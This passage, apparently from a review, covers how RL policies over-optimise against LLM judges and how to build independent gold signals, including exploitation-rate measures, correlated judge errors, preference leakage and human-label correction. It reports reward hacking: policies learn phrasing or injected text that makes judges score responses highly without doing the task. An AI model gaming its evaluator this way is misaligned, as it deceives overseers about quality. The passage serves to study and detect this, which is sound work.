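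Unanimity is weaker evidence than it appears, because judges from different developers still make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as

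k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ = 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, three would be worth 1.7. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent judges would have been wrong together on less than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on clear-cut criteria. But the correlation was similar on a set of ordinary preference comparisons. In Mahmoud and colleagues' test against the experts, the unanimous verdict matched people no better than the best single panel member did. An expert might therefore allow some credits that the whole panel rejects, so the lower bound isn't strict.

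### Measuring false credit

A rising training reward can combine real improvement with false credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at what has changed since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Their exploitation rate is

weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

where "newly credited" means that the training judge marks the criterion as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. An invented rubric with four criteria shows how it works:

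| Criterion | Weight | Training judge at step 100 | Training judge at step 125 | Panel at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | 4 | Met | Met | All accept |
| Says when to see a doctor | 5 | Unmet | Met | All accept |
| Gives the dose and its upper limit | 3 | Unmet | Met | All reject |
| Explains the main side effect | 2 | Unmet | Met | Two reject, one accepts |

The first criterion isn't new, so it is excluded. The other three have a total weight of 10. The dose criterion, with a weight of 3, is the only one that every judge rejected, so the exploitation rate is 30%. Under a majority rule, the side-effect criterion would also count, and the rate would be 50%.

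Some of the new credit was for things that all three gold judges said the response hadn't done. With the weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Using a larger policy with the weak judge didn't help. With 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

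Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the training judge accepted a response that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that a stronger model from another family may still make the same kinds of errors, but less often.

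The exploitation rate is better for diagnosing a problem than for deciding when to stop. It doesn't count criteria the policy has stopped meeting, and even at a rate of 65%, some of the new credit is deserved. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score peaked at step 250 of 475 and then stayed nearly level. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have lost only 0.45% to 1.81% of the panel's reward.

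The decline was clearer on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations every 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450, losing a quarter of what training had gained. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end. The 1.5-point fall is small, and each configuration was trained only once. However, the peak came within 100 steps of the panel's, even though the prompts, rubrics and judge were different.

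Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, use a related measure for models that answer questions about images. They select the responses that earn more training reward than the initial model's did and use a stronger judge to measure what share of them exploit the reward. If this share is higher than among all responses, the gains in reward are concentrated on bad answers. They found this pattern with several rewards, although the judge came from the same Qwen3-VL family as the policies. Because they compare with the initial model rather than the last checkpoint, their measure shows the effect of the whole run instead of what the policy is learning now.

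### A steeper fall on unfamiliar prompts

Yang and colleagues tested their policies further from the training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and graded it every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. Scores from the training judge and the gold judge both rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the gap had grown from 29 to 44 points.

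The gold score averaged 28.2% over the last 200 steps, 3 points below its peak. Some of that difference is probably luck, because the peak is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements.

Chance can't explain the decline in the science run. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell by 22 points, to about 46%, by step 600. Policies with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters also declined sharply on ResearchQA. A team would have lost much more in this case by following the training reward, which averaged about 95% at the end of the 8-billion-parameter run.

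When the two judges disagreed, the training judge was almost always the one that accepted. At step 600 on HealthBench-Hard, the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected 41.5% of all criteria, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. On ResearchQA the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automated rewards and finds that LLM judges wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject. It concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger can make quality stall or collapse.

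Yang and colleagues' remedy was to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. This barely changed the peak and mostly slowed the decline after it.

### Can a biased judge bend the curve?

Yang and colleagues' conclusion depends on the argument that a fixed bias in the gold judge shifts the judge's whole curve but can't make the curve fall.

The argument also covers a judge that makes both kinds of error at constant rates. Let q be the share of criteria that responses truly meet, a the share of unmet criteria that the judge wrongly accepts, and r the share of met criteria that it wrongly rejects. The judge's average score then follows the formula given earlier for a human panel's approval, which rearranges to

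a + (1 − a − r) q

With a = 10% and r = 5%, the score is 0.10 + 0.85q. The errors raise the bottom of the curve and flatten it slightly, but the highest q still gets the highest score. This holds whenever a + r is below 1.

Like a panel of human raters, an LLM judge fails as a gold signal if its error rates change during the run. If q falls from 50% to 45% while a rises from 10% to 25%, the gold score rises from 52.5% to 56.5%, so the team continues a run that is getting worse. If q instead stays at 50% but the judge marks down the policy's new style and r rises from 5% to 20%, the score falls from 52.5% to 45%. This would look exactly like over-optimisation, and the team might stop a run that had done no harm.

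Error rates do seem to change in this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, though that study did not train a policy against the checker. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes two trained checkpoints whose judge-based scores stayed high even though many of their answers weren't valid code, a problem that a simple syntax check would have revealed.

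A judge can have exactly the same preference throughout a run and still produce a curve of the wrong shape, because the policy changes how often it satisfies that preference. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a controlled version of this, in which the researchers added a constant bonus of 0.5 to the training score of any response with a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

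Suppose a gold judge had the same preference, and the share of responses with the feature rose from 10% to 60%. The average bonus would rise from 0.05 to 0.30, enough to hide a fall in quality of up to 0.25. A fixed bias is therefore harmless only if it affects every checkpoint equally, and a preference for lists or long answers doesn't, because the policy can learn to write more of them.

The policies also tended to find a bias sooner when the feature it favored was more common in good responses than in bad ones. This is a bad sign for gold judges, since judges from different families have probably all learned to reward features that usually accompany good answers.

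Because of this limitation, Yang and colleagues also examined the responses. Late in training, these were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every response to the science prompts reached the length limit. These seem unlikely to be good answers that the gold judge scored too low, so the 22-point fall very likely reflects a real loss of quality. It is less clear whether the smaller medical decline does.

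A more direct check is to measure the gold judge's errors on the policy's own responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a judge's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection at both the start and the end of training. Domain experts can grade a sample from each of those checkpoints and one from near the gold peak. In the example where the gold score rose to 56.5%, they would find that the wrong acceptance rate, a, had risen to 25%. Solving the formula for q gives (0.565 − 0.25) / 0.70, or 45%, so quality had fallen.

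## When the gold signal is fooled as well

A gold score that falls while the training reward rises is good evidence of over-optimisation, but a rising gold score is much weaker evidence of improvement, because the policy may be exploiting errors that the gold judge shares with the training reward. The previous example used invented figures, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case.

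### A gold score that kept rising

Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their gold judge, the same model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on those scores to serve as training judges. They then trained policies from three starting models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

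Some training judges gave a score without reasoning first. With these judges, the gold score peaked and then fell, while most policies reached the highest possible training reward. Peaks were generally later and higher with larger judges, but every policy was badly over-optimised by the end, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent this.

Other training judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. Liu and colleagues had trained them to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges, the gold score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A team that kept the checkpoint with the highest gold score would have kept one of the last checkpoints.

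Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 responses from one of these policies. The responses contained text that led the judge to score them highly even though they didn't do the task. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still missed it.

A standard benchmark would not have exposed the problem either. Arena-Hard-V2 has different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each response with a baseline model's instead of scoring it alone. The same policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts. But another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower, so the starting model matters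 too.

### What the training judge had learned from the gold judge

Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train reasoning judges that never saw the gold judge's reasoning, rewarding them for matching the gold judge's scores. Policies trained with these judges showed the usual peak and dip.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
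| 4B, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoned without having seen it | 85.1 | Peaked and fell |
| 8B, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoned without having seen it | 86.0 | Peaked and fell |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peaked and fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Peaked and fell |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.)

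Agreement with the gold judge doesn't explain the difference. The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with it almost equally often, and the judge that agreed most often still produced a dip.

A more likely explanation is that the training judges learned the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning. The gold score dips when the policy exploits errors that only the training judge makes. If the training judge has learned to reason like the gold judge, the two share more errors, and exploiting a shared error raises both scores.

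The experiment doesn't prove this. Learning from the gold judge's reasoning may have made the training judges harder to fool. The easy tricks would then have stopped working, leaving the policy with tricks that fool strong judges in general. GPT-4.1's verdicts fit this explanation, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. But it comes from the same developer as GPT-OSS-120B, so the two may share weaknesses for other reasons.

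Two further results don't settle the matter. Judges that learned from shortened versions of the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that the gold judge scored lower, but longer reasoning could mean either closer imitation or more careful judging. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge that had learned the gold judge's reasoning still produced a dip, though a milder one than its non-reasoning counterpart did, so sharing the reasoning isn't always enough to hide over-optimisation.

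A better test, which Liu and colleagues didn't run, would be to teach the training judge another developer's reasoning, at the same accuracy, and see whether GPT-OSS-120B was still fooled. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that errors a policy learns against one judge can also fool judges from other families, so an unrelated gold judge would probably reduce the problem without eliminating it.

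The result matters in practice because an obvious way to save money is to train a small judge to imitate a strong one and keep the strong one as the gold signal. A team that does this should at least keep the gold judge's written reasoning out of the small judge's training data. It would be safer to train the small judge to imitate one strong model and use a different strong model as the gold signal.

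### A rubric that leaves things out

A gold judge can also apply its instructions correctly and still score a worse policy higher if its rubric omits something important. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong training judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together and peaked near the end, so neither curve gave a reason to stop early.

The researchers then had the panel compare the final checkpoint with the initial model on 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the initial model on 78.4%. They also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

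| Quality, rated without the rubric | Initial model | Final checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, which is the quality these rubrics mostly reward. The final checkpoint met 60% of the criteria requiring a safety disclaimer, up from 26%, but the judges who didn't see the rubric rated its responses slightly less safe. Adding a line about consulting a doctor satisfies such a criterion without making the rest of the advice safer.

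The size of the reversal depends partly on what the rubric-free judges were instructed to reward. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. They also rated conciseness, as one of five qualities, before giving an overall score. These criteria favour the initial model, and no doctors or patients checked the result. On HealthBench prompts, the same judges' overall scores fell much less, by 0.24 points. Still, factual correctness fell on both sets of prompts, which is a serious fault in medical advice.

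A stronger training judge reduced the loss in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a larger panel using the training rubric would not have detected the remaining loss, so at least one gold measurement should have a judge choose the better response overall without seeing the training criteria.

### Judges that favour related models

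A judge may also overrate a policy that has learned from a model related to the judge. To measure this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned copies against one another.

Li and colleagues compared the win rate a student got from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it got from its own teacher and the other student's teacher. If its own teacher gave it 60% and the other teacher gave it 40%, the average would be 50% and its own teacher's excess would be 10 points, or 20% of the average. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage for the two students in a pair.

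For students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, leakage depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them (GPT-4o, judged by GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote them (GPT-4o, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

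The effect isn't universal. For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, leakage was close to zero.

These students learned by copying text, whereas an RLHF policy learns from a judge's scores. The study's closest comparison is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses ranked by a judge, and there the leakage was only 5.2%. This smaller effect may matter more for a stopping decision, because an advantage that the policy gains from a related training judge grows during the run and so could move the gold peak. If the policy copied text from a relative of the gold judge before RLHF began, the initial model already has the advantage, and a constant advantage doesn't move the peak.

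Estimates of self-preference vary a good deal. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the effect as real but small, uneven and mostly due to style. It cites a study of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own responses and nine favoured the other model's. It also cites a study in which judges that never graded their own responses still rated responses from their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher.

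Hiding which model wrote a response helps with only part of the problem. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models make selections instead of writing text. The judges no longer favoured their own selections when they didn't know who had made them. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false. Hiding names helped much less with the written medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, probably because the judges could still see their style.

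Longer responses could make this worse during a run. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference grew with response length on HealthBench and on a programming benchmark, possibly because longer responses are harder to check. If the same holds across a run's checkpoints, a gold judge from the policy's family would increasingly overrate the policy as its answers got longer.

### Training on the gold signal

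If the gold judge is better than the training judge, it is tempting to include its score in the reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × training judge's score + λ × gold judge's score

Training on the gold judge's scores may well produce a better policy, but the gold score can then no longer serve as a check, because the policy earns reward for triggering the gold judge's errors too. The gold score should rise with the training reward for as long as the optimisation works, whether or not the responses are improving.

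*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves an AI agent, using a judge's score as its target. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system found phrasing that the judge favoured. Nothing in the score distinguished this from real progress. High initial accuracy is little protection, because a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as part of the reward in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026).

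Using the better judge may still help. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that alternated between a flawed checker and a perfectly accurate one. Using the accurate checker every ten steps turned a lasting plateau into a delay, but preventing a complete collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature that the flawed checker wrongly rewarded. A real gold judge is not perfectly accurate, so it would probably help less.

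A team can reasonably decide that the improvement from adding the gold judge to the reward is worth losing it as a check. The team then needs a new gold signal, unrelated to either judge in the reward. It also needs one if the gold judge enters training indirectly, for example if the team used the judge's scores to select fine-tuning examples or revised the training rubric until the gold score went up.

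### Testing whether the gold signal is independent

The easiest check is to write down, before the run, where each model came from. For the policy, the training judge and the gold judge, the record should list the base model, the source of the fine-tuning examples, and the people or models that supplied the labels. It should also list who wrote the rubrics. Listing only the developers isn't enough. Liu and colleagues avoided a Qwen model as their gold judge because their training judges were Qwen models, but the gold judge's scores and reasoning still connected it to the training judges.

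The record will have gaps, because most developers don't disclose their training data. Asking the judge whether a response came from a related model won't fill them. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify responses from their own student models, the judges did no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three groups of student models apart was right 82% of the time, so the responses did contain traces of their origin.

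A team can also count how often two judges are wrong on the same human-labelled items, as it would when vetting a held-out reward model. If the judges are wrong at rates e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share b of the items, the correlation between their errors is

φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items and both are wrong on 25%, the correlation between their errors is 0.76, almost twice the average that Kohli found. The items should include responses from late in the run, because by then the policy may have learned to exploit an error that both judges make.

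Kohli's results are also a reason to measure the correlation between judges instead of inferring it from who developed them. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different model families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Human labels were more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth four to six independent votes, while the nine judges together were worth two to two and a half.

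A second judge should differ from the first in format as well as origin. If the gold judge scores single responses against a rubric, the second can compare pairs without one. Mahmoud and colleagues found their reversal this way, and the method needs only a few checkpoints. It can still fail. Liu and colleagues' policy scored high on Arena-Hard-V2, even though that benchmark differed from their gold judge in both format and prompts. But the score alone should have raised suspicion, because it is implausible that further training on a judge's scores would make an 8-billion-parameter model a better writer than Gemini 2.5.

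The team should also remeasure the gold judge's agreement with people late in the run, using fresh examples. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) did this at four stages of training, with a trained practitioner ranking 20 pairs of responses at each stage. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 of the 80 pairs, or about 78%. With only 20 pairs per stage, that rate has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, which is too wide to track changes in agreement between stages.

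A fall in agreement can also be harmless, because a policy's responses become more alike as it improves, and the better one is harder to pick. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. When people and the judge compare a late checkpoint with the initial model, their disagreements should go both ways. If in nearly all of them the judge prefers the late checkpoint and people prefer the initial model, the policy has probably learned to exploit the judge. The human raters need enough time and expertise to check the answers, since a policy can also learn to mislead hurried ones.

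Finally, somebody should read the responses. If a fault appears in a share p of them, the chance that n randomly chosen responses all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of thirty therefore has only about a 4% chance of missing a fault that affects 10% of responses, and in Liu and colleagues' case the first response would probably have revealed the problem. A random sample is worth reading at every candidate checkpoint, along with the responses whose gold scores have risen most. A sudden acceleration in the gold score, like the one after step 700, is a good reason to read some immediately.

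## Choosing among the three and combining them

The three kinds of gold signal differ far more in price than in accuracy. Scoring a response costs a little over a cent with a strong LLM judge, a fraction of that with a held-out reward model, and from sixty cents to several dollars with a human rater. Most teams can therefore afford to use a model at every checkpoint but human raters at only a few.

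### What the judgements cost

Yang and colleagues give the prices of their two judges per million tokens. GPT-4o-mini costs $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 and $15. Suppose each judgement takes 2,000 input tokens (instructions, prompt, rubric and response) and 500 output tokens. One judgement then costs

- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 2,000 × $3/10⁶ + 500 × $15/10⁶ = $0.0135
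- GPT-4o-mini: 2,000 × $0.15/10⁶ + 500 × $0.60/10⁶ = $0.0006

A 600-step run with a gold evaluation every 20 steps needs 30 evaluations. With 1,000 prompts in each, that is 30,000 judgements, or $405 at the stronger judge's price. If the policy writes 2,048 responses per step, the run produces about 1.23 million training responses, and scoring them all would cost about $16,600 with the stronger judge or $740 with the cheaper one.

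These figures depend on how much the judge writes. A judge that reasons at length before grading might produce 2,000 output tokens, which would raise the price of the 30 gold evaluations from $405 to $1,080.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers earned £9 an hour, about $12, for labelling TikTok comments as hateful or not. Each label cost $0.083, or about 25 seconds of work. Long answers take longer to judge. At three minutes each, the limit in Wen and colleagues' reading task, the same hourly rate comes to $0.60 per judgement, or $18,000 for 30,000 judgements. At the $1.50 to $3 per judgement that Wen and colleagues paid, the total would be $45,000 to $90,000.

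Unusable answers make crowdwork more expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid all its crowdworkers but kept only some of their answers, which raised the price of 100 examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

Human labels are closer in cost to LLM labels when the texts are short. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports £0.41 per example for labels from three crowdworkers, and estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive model, assuming 10,000 tokens per example. The crowdworkers finished each study within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks.

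The same paper assumes that running one's own model costs at most $0.25 per million tokens. At that price, a held-out reward model could process 2,500 tokens for about $0.0006. Its main cost is the training data. Collecting 10,000 new comparisons at $0.60 each would cost $6,000, though a team can avoid this by splitting its existing comparisons or using an open reward model.

### The three compared

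| | Human panel | Held-out reward model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per judgement | $0.60 to $3 for three minutes' work | About $0.0006, plus training | $0.0006 to $0.0135 for the two judges above |
| Turnaround | A day or two once raters are ready | Minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Noise | High: two people agree on 65% to 80% of summary pairs | None when it scores the same response again | Low at temperature 0, but swapping the order changes 9% to 17% of verdicts |
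| Closeness to the goal | Closest, if raters have the time and knowledge to check the answer | Picks the response people prefer 63% to 80% of the time | Picks it 68% of the time in chat; misses whatever its rubric omits |
| Independence from the training reward | Good with new raters, apart from habits most people share | Weakest, especially with the same labels or base model | Moderate: judges from different families share many errors |
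| Typical failure | Approves convincing wrong answers | Overrates long answers and lists | Credits half-met criteria and favours heavy formatting |

The 68% comes from *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), which compared GPT-5.2's choices with people's on about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The accuracy figures in the table come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the three signals.

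Reward models and LLM judges also share some weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias, including preferences for length and an assertive tone. A strong open reward model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both highly susceptible to several of them. Checking one against the other therefore gives weaker evidence than checking either against human judgments.

### Which suits which run

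When a run is meant to improve a chatbot's tone or helpfulness, people's preferences are the goal, so new raters are the best reference. Between panels, a reward model trained on other people's comparisons can track the run, and so can an LLM judge if the team controls for formatting. In Soumik's tests, judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, so they are good at noticing missing content. The GPT-4o release is a reason to have at least a few raters hold whole conversations with the final candidates.

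Medicine and law need a different arrangement, because specialists cost too much for routine use and lay raters may reward answers for sounding confident. An LLM judge with an expert-written rubric can score checkpoints throughout the run. A few specialists and a second LLM judge that doesn't use the rubric can then check the candidate stopping points. A reward model trained on general chat preferences would probably be a poor choice, since open reward models scored barely above chance on Meta's own comparisons.

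LLM judges are cheaper than people for long outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can read a 10,000-token report for three cents, whereas a person may need half an hour. But long outputs are harder for LLM judges to check and may increase their self-preference. Human time is probably best used to check a random sample of each report's claims against their sources.

On a small budget, correcting a cheap judge may be better value than paying for an expensive one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests this by using a judge's pairwise comparisons to find the best few items in a list. With 120 comparisons from a Llama model, correcting for its bias toward one position raised the share of top items found from 50% to 61%. Choosing the comparisons more cleverly as well raised it to 82%. Without the correction, choosing them cleverly gave only 51%, because it estimated a biased ranking more precisely.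 A frontier judge found every top item for about $0.42, so the saving matters only when a team needs very many rankings.

### Correcting judge scores with human labels

A team can combine a large number of judge scores with a small number of human labels. The judge grades N outputs from a checkpoint. People grade a random sample of n further outputs, which the judge grades too. Then

corrected mean = judge's mean on the N outputs + mean of (human − judge) on the n labelled outputs

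with variance of about

Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

The second term in the corrected mean measures how much the judge overrates or underrates this checkpoint. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that its confidence intervals are valid however bad the judge is, although a bad judge makes them wider.

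Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 1,000 outputs from a late checkpoint. People and the judge then both grade another 200 outputs. The judge accepts 146 and people accept 124. They disagree on 30 outputs, of which 26 are accepted only by the judge and 4 only by people.

- The mean of (human − judge) is (4 − 26)/200, or −11 points, so the corrected mean is 70% − 11 = 59%.
- Var(judge) is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and Var(human − judge) is 30/200 − 0.11² = 0.138.
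- The variance is 0.21/1,000 + 0.138/200 = 0.0009, which gives a 95% interval of 59% ± 5.9 points.

The judge's scores alone would have given 70% ± 2.8 points, which is precise but wrong. The human labels alone would have given 62% ± 6.7 points. The corrected figure is lower than 62% because the judge accepted 73% of the labelled outputs but only 70% of the others, which suggests that the labelled outputs were slightly easier. The corrected interval is as narrow as about 260 human labels alone would give, so adding the judge narrowed it as much as about 60 extra labels would have.

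That gain disappears if the judge is too inaccurate. With 68% agreement and an even split of preferences, the squared difference between human and judge labels averages 0.32, while the variance of the human labels is 0.25. The simple correction would then be noisier than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight λ in both terms and choosing λ from the data. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. In the worked example, the best λ is about 0.62, and the estimate becomes 60% ± 5.3 points.

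When judge scores are plentiful and optimally weighted, the share of human labels saved is about the squared correlation between the human and judge scores. At 68% agreement, the correlation is about 0.37, and this saves only 13% of human labels.

To choose between checkpoints, a team needs the difference between two means. The same rule applies, but the correlation is now between the difference in human scores and the difference in judge scores on each prompt. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied this problem with machine translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. Nominal 95% intervals from an LLM judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

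They recommend giving both systems the same inputs. Using different inputs for each raised the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. They also warn that the usual test can produce too many false positives when there are few labels, and suggest a permutation test instead.

Label savings are smaller still when two systems are alike. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared successive versions of coding agents, using software test results in place of human labels. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge narrowed the interval by only 5%, equivalent to saving about 10% of the labels. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there is little difference for the judge to predict. The same is probably true of neighbouring checkpoints. The main reason to combine human labels with judge scores is therefore to remove the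 judge's bias rather than to save labels.

How many outputs should people grade? Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the cheapest share for a closely related estimate:

share = √[(judge's price / human price) × D / (Var(human) − D)]

where D is the average squared difference between human and judge. In the worked example, D is 0.15 and Var(human) is 0.236. At $0.0135 and $0.60 per judgement, people should grade about 20% of the outputs. If a human judgement costs $3, the share falls to 9%. The formula also works for a cheap judge checked by an expensive one.

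The labelled outputs have to be a random sample. If people grade only the responses that look suspicious, the correction will exaggerate the judge's error. A team can sample difficult responses more often, as Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues do, if it gives each one less weight to compensate. The corrected mean estimates the human panel's opinion, so it includes any mistake the panel makes.

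### Why late checkpoints need new labels

The judge's bias can change between checkpoints, so measuring it once and subtracting it from every score can be misleading. Suppose the judge gave an earlier checkpoint 64%, and human labels showed that this was 4 points too high, for a corrected mean of 60%. The late checkpoint in the example above has a corrected mean of 59%. Reusing the earlier correction would have put it at 66%, and the team would have seen a 6-point improvement instead of a 1-point fall.

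Li measured how much judges' errors change between systems. Three judges assessed code from 35 public agents on 250 programming tasks. On the same tasks, they accepted failed code from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed code from the less capable half. In one upgrade, the share of tasks solved fell by 0.4 points, but according to two of the judges it rose by 8 and 9.6 points.

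Li then corrected each new version's score using the judge's error rates on the old version. Across 20 pairs of versions, this increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction inverts the earlier formula for a biased judge's average score, so it divides by 1 − a − r. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, wrongly accepted a median of 40% of failed code (a) and wrongly rejected 22% of working code (r). Its correction therefore divides by 0.38, which multiplies any shift caused by changed error rates by about 2.6. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction and shows that it needs many more labels as the judge's accuracy approaches chance.

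A shared correction, which adjusts two models' scores using error rates measured on only one of them, can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where one was 4.8 points more accurate. The shared correction put the better model 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. Using separate labels for each model with the PPI++ method gave the right order but overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points. One of the judges was close to guessing on one model's answers, and new labels can't fully make up for that.

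Li's agents and Fiedler's models are separate systems, not checkpoints from one run. An RLHF run is more concerning because the policy is trained against a judge or reward model that may share the gold judge's errors. A team should therefore collect new human labels at each candidate checkpoint, using the same prompts each time. Regrading a fixed batch of old responses is no substitute, because it can't show whether the policy has started producing new kinds of responses that the judge overrates.

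### A tiered schedule

The evidence favours using a cheap evaluator to find roughly where the peak is and more trustworthy ones to choose within that range. Li's judges ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. But in 8 of 60 comparisons between successive versions, a judge's scores showed a clear improvement that the tests didn't confirm.

For the 600-step run priced earlier, a schedule might look like this:

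| Evaluator | Checkpoints | Prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
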